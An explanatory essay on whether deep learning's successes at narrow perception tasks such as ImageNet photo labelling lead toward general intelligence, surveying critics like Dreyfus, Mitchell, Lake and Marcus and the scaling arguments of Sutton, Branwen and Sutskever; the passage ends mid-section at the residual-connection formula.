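# Do deep learning's successes at narrow perception tasks lead to general intelligence?

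## Perception tasks and the question they raise

Deep learning is a way to program a computer with examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers build a network of simple arithmetic units in many layers, show it a large set of examples, and adjust the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs are right. In 2012 such a network won the leading photo-labelling contest by a wide margin, and computer vision researchers soon abandoned their older methods.

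Labelling a photograph is a perception task, which means turning raw sensory input into a description. A program that does it well may be able to do nothing else. Researchers call a program narrow if it is competent only at the task, or small set of tasks, that its makers trained it for. General intelligence means competence across many kinds of mental task, including unfamiliar ones, though the exact definition is disputed. People have argued since 2012 about whether success at narrow perception tasks was progress towards general intelligence or a different sort of achievement.

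### How an image classifier works

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size in the 2010s, has about 150,000 numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network has to turn these into one number for each possible label.

It does this in stages. A unit in the first layer takes a small patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. The same set of weights slides across the whole image, so an edge in the top left corner produces the same response as an edge in the bottom right. Each later layer repeats the procedure on the outputs of the layer before it.

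Nobody specifies what the layers should detect. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues noted that the first layer of their network had come to consist mostly of edge and texture detectors. Higher layers respond to more complicated patterns. The numbers that a trained network computes for an image are its representation of that image, or its features. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), their Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton attribute the success of deep networks to this layering, in which features in one layer combine in many different ways to make more abstract features in the next.

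The last layer produces a score for each label, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores, the probability of label k is exp(zₖ) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all the labels. Suppose the only labels are fox, dog and cat, and their scores are 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 84%, 11% and 4%.

Training finds weights that make these probabilities good. The weights start as random numbers, so the first outputs are useless. For each labelled image, the training program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the animal is a fox and 2.17 if it is a dog. The program uses calculus to work out whether a small increase or a small decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, then changes all the weights slightly in those directions.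 It then repeats the process with more images. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) trained the network that won the 2015 contest on 256 images at a time for up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through the training set. Researchers then judge a trained network by its accuracy on images that were not used in training.

### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that paid online workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. Starting in 2010, its makers ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Entrants trained their programs on the same images, and the organisers scored the programs on 100,000 test images whose labels they kept secret. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In this debate, "ImageNet" nearly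 always means the 1,000-category benchmark, not the full collection. The contest's official measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which none of the five labels a program could offer matched the recorded one.

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, which did not use deep learning, had 26.2%. The winning version used additional training images. With only the contest's own images, the team's error was 16.4%, according to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Either way the gap was about ten points, while the next three teams finished within a point of one another. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, reprinted 2017) describes a network with 650,000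 units and 60 million weights. By 2014 every leading entrant relied on networks of the same family.

| Date | System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Contest winner, before deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, contest images only | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, contest images only | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| Early 2015 | *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, outside the contest | 4.94% |
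| Early 2015 | *Batch Normalization*, outside the contest | 4.82% |
| Late 2015 | *Deep Residual Learning*, contest winner | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet, the last winner | 2.25% |

The results from early 2015 drew particular attention because Russakovsky and colleagues had put human error at 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported the first published error below that figure, and Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, soon reported a slightly lower one. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits the contest winner of late 2015 with being the first to beat the human figure, and many people remember it that way. Both early results combined the outputs of six networks. The best single network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had an error of 5.71%, which is above the human figure.

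### What the human figure measures

The 5.1% error rate is one person's score. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 sample pictures, and asked the labeller to pick five categories. Their main labeller, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute. A second person, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0%.

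Karpathy's error rate of 5.1% was measured on 1,500 images, so it is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, and the machine's 4.94% was not distinguishable from it. The kinds of error matter more than the gap between the scores. Of Karpathy's mistakes, 37% involved fine distinctions between similar animals, in a benchmark with some 120 types of dog, and another 24% arose because he did not realise that the right category was on the list. About a fifth of the errors made by GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, were on small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, which never caused Karpathy's mistakes. GoogLeNet also did badly on photographs altered with a colour filter. To a considerable degree, then, the comparison tested knowledge of dog breeds and memory for a long list of names. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, which reported the 4.94% result, states that it did not show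 machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday things.

Five years later, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made a more thorough comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They had five people train for several weeks and then label 2,000 images. They pointed out that top-5 scoring is generous to machines, because ImageNet has exactly five categories of turtle and a program that recognises a turtle can name all five. They instead allowed one guess per image and accepted any label that correctly described something in the picture. The five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3% on the original ImageNet images. The best network of 2020, trained on a billion Instagram photographs, reached 95.5%, and a standard 50-layer network of the 2015 design reached 84.2%. All five people beat the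 networks' early-2015 level, by 3 to 9 points. They also did equally well on newly collected photographs, where every network lost accuracy. The labellers had co-written the paper, and three of them had reviewed the test images many months before, so these are the scores of unusually well-prepared people. But the claim that machines overtook humans in 2015 depends heavily on the five-guess rule and on a single labeller.

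Machines have since improved, and the benchmark has turned out to be less precise than its scores suggest. *When does dough become a bagel?*, a 2022 analysis, found that the best models scored above 97% on a cleaned subset and that nearly half of their remaining "mistakes" were correct answers. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 images that researchers commonly use for testing and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images needed more than one label. Accuracy on the old labels is still the most commonly reported number in the field.

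### Constrained tasks and open ones

Photograph labelling suited deep learning because the organisers had defined almost every part of the task in advance. The input is always one still picture, and the answer is always an entry in a list of 1,000. A computer can mark each answer instantly, and every label has more than a thousand worked examples. Speech transcription has much the same form.

Planning a journey in a strange city is unlike a narrow perception task. A traveller going from the airport to a friend's flat must first decide what to look at, such as a map, a timetable, the weather or the queue at the taxi rank. There is no list of permitted answers. A good plan balances money, time and the risk of missing the last train, and different travellers would grade the same plan differently. The traveller also hasn't practised on a thousand earlier arrivals in this city. People manage by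 recombining things they learned elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues use a similar example, driving in a city with unusual traffic rules, to illustrate this ability, which they thought the networks of their day largely lacked.

Andrew Ng, who then led artificial intelligence research at the Chinese internet company Baidu, offered business readers a well-known rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it "either now or in the near future". His examples in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016) were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. He repeated the rule in an interview with Fortune (2017). Ng based it on his observation that nearly all recent progress had come from software that maps an input A to a simple response B. Such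 software needs a great many examples of both, such as tens to hundreds of thousands of pictures for a photo tagger or tens of thousands of hours of audio for a speech recogniser. He saw no clear path yet to higher levels of intelligence. His rule was a sensible summary of what companies could build in 2016, but it concerns tasks taken one at a time, each with its own data and network, so a company that automated a hundred of them could still have only a hundred narrow systems.

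### Three claims inside one question

The claim that success at perception "leads to" general intelligence can mean at least three things, and people who seem to disagree about it often have different meanings in mind.

One claim is that the features a network learns while labelling photographs are useful for other tasks. Improvement on one task caused by training on another is called transfer. In an early case from the contest itself, a University of Amsterdam team entered the 2014 object detection event, where a program must find and outline every object in a scene. Its score rose from 32.0% to 35.4% when the team added the photograph-labelling images to its training data. The usual way to exploit transfer has two stages. Pretraining is the first, broad stage, nowadays usually on a very large body of text, images or both. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained network on a particular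 task, often with far fewer examples. Pretraining need not use human labels. Bengio and colleagues point out that a label chosen from N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits, or about ten bits per picture for ImageNet, while the picture itself contains vastly more. Much pretraining therefore consists of hiding part of the data, such as a word in a sentence, and training the network to fill it in.

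A separate claim is that a high score on a perception benchmark predicts that a system will be good at other things too. This could tend to be true even if no features carried over, for instance because the laboratories with the best vision systems also have the most computers. It could also be false even if features transferred well between vision tasks. People find the inference natural because they are used to judging other people, and someone who can name 120 kinds of dog can also cross a road. The inference has a poor record with machines. People once treated chess as a proxy for thinking, but stopped after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as Deni Ellis Béchard recalls in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025). Béchard also reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's opposing complaint that people downgrade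 any ability as soon as a machine acquires it.

The remaining claim is that the learning procedure behind the 2012 result becomes general through scaling, which means increasing model size, data and computing power while keeping the method the same. If so, the photograph labeller was early evidence for the method, not a small general intelligence itself. Kaiming He and colleagues made a modest forecast of this type in late 2015, when they wrote that they expected the design principle of their contest winner to apply to problems outside vision. The policy researcher Miles Brundage was more sceptical. In a passage quoted by the blogger srconstantin in January 2017, he described progress so far as "general approaches for building narrow systems", and denied that this amounted to much progress on general approaches for building general ones. At that time the same procedure could produce a photograph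 labeller, a speech recogniser or a player of Atari games, but each was a separate network. Srconstantin agreed with Brundage, and suspected that deep learning might suit sensory data better than language and symbols.

One sign that a system has moved beyond that condition is zero-shot performance, meaning success at a task without any training examples of it. The 2012 network could not attempt this because its last layer had only 1,000 outputs, one for each label, and it had no way to receive an instruction.

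The models at the centre of the debate in late 2026 are very different. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), is a single model for many kinds of work. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* quotes the company as reporting leading results on nearly every benchmark it tried, including tests of software engineering, scientific research and vision. The later Claude Opus 5 is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, it accepts up to a million tokens (word fragments or their equivalent in image data) at once. Users tell such models what to do in ordinary words, whether the task is labelling a photograph or writing a program. General-purpose models have also begun to correct ImageNet.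 Volkov and colleagues describe a trial on difficult images in which trained human labellers reviewed their disagreements with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and accepted the model's answer in whole or in part in about half of the cases.

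## The view that pattern recognition lacks essential ingredients

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized optimism about artificial intelligence (AI) long before deep learning worked. His 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* described a recurring pattern of early, dramatic success followed by sudden difficulty, as Chauvet recounts in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018). Dreyfus later called the reasoning behind the optimism the first-step fallacy, a term he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that research has been moving along a continuum that ends in AI, so that any improvement to a program, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

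In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, updated the argument for the deep learning era. She denies that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Her examples of supposed first steps toward general intelligence are Deep Blue, IBM's later Watson system, and GPT-3, a large language model (a network trained to continue text) from OpenAI. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle has always been a lack of common sense.

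Applied to photograph labelling, the argument has three premises:

1. A system can label photographs well just by learning which visual patterns go with which labels.
2. General intelligence requires other abilities, such as working out causes and pursuing unfamiliar goals.
3. Learning more patterns, or learning them better, does not produce those abilities.

It follows that better photograph labelling is not progress towards general intelligence.

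The argument depends on premise 3. Hardly anyone disputes that a system can label photographs without being able to plan, or that general intelligence requires planning. The monkey analogy is persuasive because everybody knows that trees are short, but in 2021 nobody knew how far deep learning could go. Mitchell acknowledged this uncertainty and said it was debated whether more layers and training data would bring understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. Her GPT-3 example also looks weaker now. GPT-3's successors hold conversations, write programs and solve olympiad mathematics problems, so it was reasonable to call GPT-3 a step towards more general systems.

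Dreyfus would have questioned premise 1 as well, because he did not think recognition was simple. According to Chauvet, he held that a program could match people at recognition only if it could tell essential features from inessential ones, use cues at the fringes of awareness and take account of context. On that view, recognizing things as people do involves some common sense. The ImageNet networks evidently reached high scores without much common sense, since new photographs lowered their accuracy but not people's.

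### Five missing ingredients

A defender of premise 3 has to say what is missing and why more pattern learning would not supply it. In 2016, the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman answered the first question in detail. They contrasted pattern recognition, finding features that predict a label or a reward, with model building, working out how the world produces what we see. A person with a model can explain an event, imagine how it might have gone differently and plan to change it. Lake and colleagues named five ingredients of this ability that the deep networks of the time mostly lacked.

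Intuitive physics and intuitive psychology appear in infancy. By about two months, babies expect objects to keep existing, hold together, move along smooth paths and not pass through one another. Infants also understand that other people have goals and beliefs, so a child who watches an expert play a video game can infer what the expert is trying to collect or avoid. The other ingredients concern learning. A causal model represents how something came about, such as the pen strokes that produced a handwritten letter. Compositionality is the ability to make new ideas by recombining familiar parts. Learning to learn means using knowledge from earlier tasks to learn later ones faster.

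Handwriting illustrates several of these ingredients. The standard benchmark for reading handwritten digits provides 6,000 training images of each digit. A person who sees one example of an unfamiliar letter can recognise it in someone else's handwriting, write new versions and divide it into strokes. After seeing a few related letters, the person can also invent another that suits the same alphabet.

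Lake and colleagues' other main example was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes before time runs out. DQN, a 2015 system from the company DeepMind, learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score, with a separately trained network for each. For every possible joystick move, the network estimates how many points will follow. Training pushes each estimate towards this target:

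Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current screen, a is the move, r is the number of points the move earns immediately, and s′ is the next screen. The last term is the highest estimate for any move a′ from s′, multiplied by γ, a number slightly below 1 that gives later points less weight. When playing, the program picks the move with the highest estimate.

DQN trained on about 924 hours of Frostbite and scored less than 10% as much as a professional player who had practised for two hours. A later variant reached 172% of the professional's score, but it had reached only 8% after 100 hours and was hardly better than random play after five. Two of the four researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice. That was an informal trial with two players, but the gap in experience is so large that a more careful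 trial would be unlikely to close it.

The researchers then imagined new goals for the same game, such as touching every ice floe exactly once, beating a friend by as little as possible, or getting the lowest possible score. A person can attempt any of these immediately, because knowing how the floes move is separate from knowing what earns points. DQN's estimates mix the two, so an engineer would have to retrain the network for each goal. Even for the lowest score, choosing the move with the lowest estimate would not work, because each estimate assumes that all later moves will aim for a high score.

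A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because the human player brings years of experience and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point in other words. They took no position on whether the ingredients are innate or learned, and suggested that future networks might have them. Their evidence therefore shows that a network trained from scratch on one task lacks these ingredients, but it does not establish premise 3, because training on much broader material might supply them.

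### Marcus's ten concerns

Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, concluded in *Deep Learning* (2018) that the field must supplement deep learning with other techniques to reach general intelligence. He listed ten concerns. He argued that deep learning needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, had no natural way to represent hierarchical structure such as grammar, and did poorly at open-ended inference. He also argued that it was opaque, made little use of prior knowledge, and could not inherently distinguish causes from correlations. His remaining concerns were that it relied on the world being stable, gave answers that people could not fully trust, and was hard to engineer with.

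Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and worked best with thousands or millions of examples. To show that people can learn this way, he invented the word "schmister" for a sister aged between 10 and 21. Anyone who hears the definition can say at once whether they have a schmister.

On transfer, he cited experiments that changed a task slightly after training. A successor to DQN had learned the brick-breaking game Breakout, but it failed when researchers altered the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 models that answered questions about a passage of text. When they added a distracting sentence to the passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

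Open-ended inference and prior knowledge are closely related concerns. Marcus asked whether one could make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin. People can answer such questions without training on them because they combine facts from very different sources. Marcus thought this kind of reasoning called for entirely different sorts of tools alongside deep learning.

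Marcus traced many of these problems to a failure he had found in 1997, when he trained small networks to copy a number, f(x) = x. Inputs and outputs were in binary, with one unit per digit. After training on even numbers only, the networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, giving 14 (1110) for 15 (1111), for example. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output unit learned to stay at 0 whatever the input. Adding more units and layers did not help. Marcus concluded that such networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but cannot extrapolate beyond them. One could defend the networks because "copy the other digits and end with 0" also fits the training examples perfectly, but people usually guess the simpler rule of copying every digit, and a general system would need to make similar guesses.

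Marcus's remedy, explained in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), was to combine deep learning with symbol manipulation, the older approach in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols. In a rule such as x = y + 2, the variables x and y are placeholders. Binding gives a variable a value, and an operation then acts on that value, whatever it is. If y is 5, x is 7. A program with the rule "output x" copies 15 as easily as 14, with no training on odd numbers. Marcus expected deep learning to keep handling much of perception and symbols to play a vital role in abstract reasoning.

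### How the concerns have fared

Nine of Marcus's ten headings contain the words "thus far", so taken literally they describe the limits of systems in 2018. They become predictions when combined with his conclusion that deep learning alone would not overcome those limits.

| Concern | Testable version | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Networks cannot learn a concept from a definition | Failed, though training still takes vast amounts of data |
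| Transfer | Small, irrelevant changes cause large drops in accuracy | Held in tests up to 2025 |
| Hierarchy | Networks cannot master grammar | Failed |
| Inference | Networks cannot draw conclusions that a text leaves unstated | Failed |
| Opacity | Developers cannot fully explain a network's answers | Held |
| Prior knowledge | Everyday questions need other tools | Failed |
| Causation | Marcus offered no clear test | Too vague |
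| Stable world | Accuracy falls on material newer than the training data | Held in at least one case |
| Trust | Systems that are usually right still make bizarre errors | Held |
| Engineering | Marcus offered no measure of difficulty | Too vague |

The predictions about language and common sense did worst. Current chatbots answer the carrot question and can apply the definition of a schmister. Their training data may include both examples, which have been in print for years, but they also handle words and questions that a user has just made up. Mitchell, who remains a critic, wrote in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that language models have clearly grasped the syntax of language. Inference now extends well beyond everyday questions. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working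 on for several weeks. He called this a dramatic advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The concern about transfer has held up better. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, much as Jia and Liang had added sentences to passages. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190. According to the Yale Review article, every model the Apple team tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such versions than on the originals. The article also reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data stopped, and much worse on later ones.

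Mitchell describes a similar weakness in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of a talk she gave in 2025. Other researchers had reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis repeated the puzzles with invented alphabets, which either changed the order of some letters or used symbols instead of letters. People did about as well as before, and the GPT models did substantially worse. All of these tests show that the weakness persisted long after the networks Marcus was writing about. But they used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how much of it remains in the models of late 2026.

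Marcus's broadest claims are hard to test. He wrote in 2018 that deep learning might be approaching a wall, but didn't say how anyone would recognise it. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that new versions of GPT had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus accepted that correct answers had become more likely, but saw no reason to think that GPT had gained "cognitive models of the world". If no set of correct answers could count as evidence of such models, his claim cannot be refuted, but it also predicts very little.

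Marcus has since made a much clearer prediction. He bet Miles Brundage that AI systems would not be able to do at least eight of ten agreed, demanding tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage, who had once doubted that the field was making much progress on general systems, will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, while Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins. Marcus also forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such forecasts, judged him correct.

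### The critics in 2026 and the reply to them

Marcus now believes events have vindicated his proposal about symbols. In April 2026 he examined leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which is a language model inside a larger conventional program. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* he reported that a central file of 3,167 lines was largely a set of if-then rules with 486 branch points, and he called the product neurosymbolic, a hybrid of neural networks and symbol manipulation. But he had written in 2018 that virtually all the world's software is built on symbols, and by that standard any neural network inside an app is part of a hybrid. He has a better case when a model writes a program and runs it to get an exact answer, because the symbolic part then does some of the reasoning, though the neural network still determines what the program is.

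Purpose-built hybrids have had some success. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger combined a symbolic program with a neural one, and the combination outscored either alone on a test of abstract reasoning, although large general-purpose models score far higher. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus welcomed a different hybrid that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its neural rival, but noted that its makers had built it for one purpose. Marcus regards symbols as only a starting point. In a September 2025 New York Times essay, summarised by Simanaitis (2025) in *Rethinking A.I. Part 2*, he also asked for proper world models and for core knowledge in place of learning from scratch. Lake and colleagues had asked for similar things nine years earlier.

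Mitchell's position has changed more. In 2021 she wrote that deep-learning systems often could not learn the abstract concepts they would need for new tasks. In the Yale Review article she accepts that current systems can assist or even replace human intelligence in some domains, but argues that their intelligence is unlike ours. She calls it jagged, meaning excellent on some problems and surprisingly poor on others that look similar. Andrej Karpathy, whose labelling provided the human score on ImageNet, introduced the phrase "jagged intelligence" in July 2024, according to *Phrase*, a mailing-list post on its origin. Mitchell notes that in people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones, but that this is not true of AI systems. This is another reason not to infer other abilities from a high benchmark score. Jaggedness is less of a problem for the claim that the learning method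 becomes more general, because a system can gain many abilities even if it gains them unevenly.

Defenders of deep learning reply that large networks have acquired several of the missing abilities without anyone building them in. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 ImageNet winner and later co-founded OpenAI, argued in 2023 that predicting the next word well requires an understanding of the world, and that networks trained to do it were learning a world model. These networks are trained much like a photograph labeller, but they choose among the words of a vocabulary instead of 1,000 labels. Mitchell gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A network that has learned something about grades and fairness will give "deserved" a higher probability than "grapes", which lowers its loss. Over a vast body of text, knowledge about falling objects, jealous friends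 and broken machines lowers the loss in the same way.

This reply damages premise 3 badly. Networks learned grammar, common-sense knowledge and the ability to follow a new instruction from examples, without engineers programming them in. It is less clear that they learned the kind of model Lake and colleagues had in mind. Mitchell's study compared people with OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models on simple visual puzzles. Correct answers came with the intended rule about 70% of the time for the models and about 90% for people. Sutskever himself said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called the problem fundamental. The abilities also came mainly from training on text, and later on conversations, programs and human feedback. Nobody obtained them by training a network on more labelled photographs, so Dreyfus's argument remains sound for the photograph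 labeller, even though it failed for the method used to train it.

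## The view that the same method becomes general when scaled up

The best-known defence of general-purpose methods is Rich Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program through trial and error and rewards), described a pattern that had recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, and the program improves for a while. Then progress stalls, and a simpler method that can use far more computing power overtakes it. The lesson is bitter because the researchers lose to a method they consider crude.

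Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed chess researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed a similar pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later did better still with even less built-in knowledge. Early vision programs looked for edges and other features that engineers had chosen. By 2019, Sutton wrote, deep networks had replaced these programs and kept little more than convolution, which slides the same weights across the whole image. He concluded that two methods, search and learning, seem to keep improving as long as computing power grows.

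Sutton picked his examples to illustrate the lesson, so they can't show how often the reverse happens. The examples are also all narrow systems. Deep Blue, for instance, could not play Go. This fits Miles Brundage's remark that the field had general approaches for building narrow systems. To conclude that a general method will produce a general system, one must also argue that a single network will acquire many abilities at once if its training data are varied enough.

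### The scaling hypothesis

The writer Gwern Branwen made this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. On the strong version of the hypothesis, once researchers find one network design that suits many kinds of data, they can simply train larger networks. Sophisticated behaviour would then emerge because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on everything in its training data. Branwen compared this to evolution, since the human brain looks much like a scaled-up version of other primates' brains.

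Branwen wrote that DeepMind held a weaker version of this view, in which scale mattered but researchers would still have to invent the right algorithm for each component of a mind, one after another. OpenAI bet on the strong version. Branwen quotes Sutskever, who thought the ideas behind large networks had been around for some time, but people had lacked the data, the computing power and finally the "conviction" to put them together.

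GPT-3 made the strong version look much more plausible. It had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Yet a user could type in a few examples of a task, such as unscrambling anagrams, and GPT-3 would often complete the next one correctly with no change to its weights. Nobody had designed this ability, and GPT-2 had shown little of it. In a 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen judged that the hypothesis had held up.

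### Why predicting text might require many abilities

Sutskever's claim that good prediction requires an understanding of the world is easier to assess with a numerical example. Suppose a story begins: "Ruth bought nine eggs and dropped four of them on the pavement. Determined that her father should never find out, she put the rest in the kitchen and told him that she had bought". The next word is probably "five". A reader who expects it has recognized that the dropped eggs broke, subtracted four from nine, and worked out that Ruth will lie by giving the number her father can count for himself.

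Four imaginary networks might handle the last word as follows.

| What the network has learned | Probability of "five" | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A number from one to ten comes next | 10% | 3.32 |
| Stories tend to repeat numbers they have already mentioned | 5% | 4.32 |
| Five eggs survived, but Ruth may or may not lie | 45% | 1.15 |
| Ruth will hide the accident | 90% | 0.15 |

As for a photograph labeller, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, but here the logarithm is base 2, so the loss is measured in bits. The physics, the subtraction and the guess about Ruth's motives together reduce the loss on one word by more than three bits. The second network does worse than the first on this story, although its rule would help with many others.

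A network could also memorise answers, and networks do a lot of this early in training. Branwen replies that memorising eventually takes up more of the network than learning the procedure would. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, and one for numbers below a million has a trillion, but the procedure for adding hardly gets any longer. With enough varied examples, a network that adds will outperform a network of the same size that memorises sums. Similarly, a few odd numbers among the training examples would have been evidence against the rule that Marcus's number-copying networks learned.

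Most words in a text don't depend on this kind of reasoning, so it lowers the average loss very little. Branwen gives rough figures for how the loss falls as a network learns. Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and progress is slow after that. Learning to call Janelle "she", instead of picking "he" or "she" at random, lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits. Taking into account ten sentences later that a character has died lowers it by less than 0.0001 bits. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits. If this is roughly right, networks acquire the abilities people associate with intelligence last, after the easier gains, and a small drop in loss late in training can matter more than a large one at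 the start.

Branwen had known for years the argument that perfectly predicting text would require understanding it, but had not found it convincing. A real network might need more text than exists, or might use all its capacity to memorise facts. Many algorithms are universal in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind, and the argument still depends on results from actual models.

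Computer scientists often put the same point in terms of compression. As Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*, if a model gives the next token a probability p, a computer can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, and anyone with the same model can decode it. The fourth network above needs 0.15 bits for "five" and the first needs 3.32. The sum of these figures over a whole text is the size of the smallest file the model can produce, and arithmetic coding gets within a couple of bits of that size. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the loss that developers minimise in pretraining. So training a network to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.

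In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model's predictive ability extends to images and audio. They used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress small pieces of ImageNet photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. Chinchilla compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. The model had evidently learned to pick up patterns in data very unlike its training text. But these figures leave out the size of the model, which is far larger than the files it compressed, so it isn't a practical way to save disk space.

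Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the argument its current form in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He maintains that the techniques of modern AI, which may look like a collection of methods for particular abilities, are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. Raschka (2026) divides the work similarly in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, where pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

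### What language models took from image recognition

The broad models of 2026 developed from networks that predicted text, not from scaled-up networks for labelling photographs. Language researchers borrowed a lot of engineering and training procedures from image recognition, but not the features used to recognise dogs and mushrooms.

Language models owe their hardware, among other things, to earlier work on image recognition. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained their 2012 ImageNet network for five to six days on two graphics cards, which video games had made cheap and which can do very many multiplications at once. Others had trained neural networks on such chips before, but the ImageNet result made the practice standard. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language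 models. Its largest model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. For each token, a transformer calculates which other tokens are relevant and mixes information from them into that token's representation.

The transformer also reuses an idea from the network that won the 2015 ImageNet contest. Before then, adding layers could make a network worse. He and colleagues found that an ordinary network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the images it had trained on. Their solution was the residual connection, in which a block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

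output = x + F(x)

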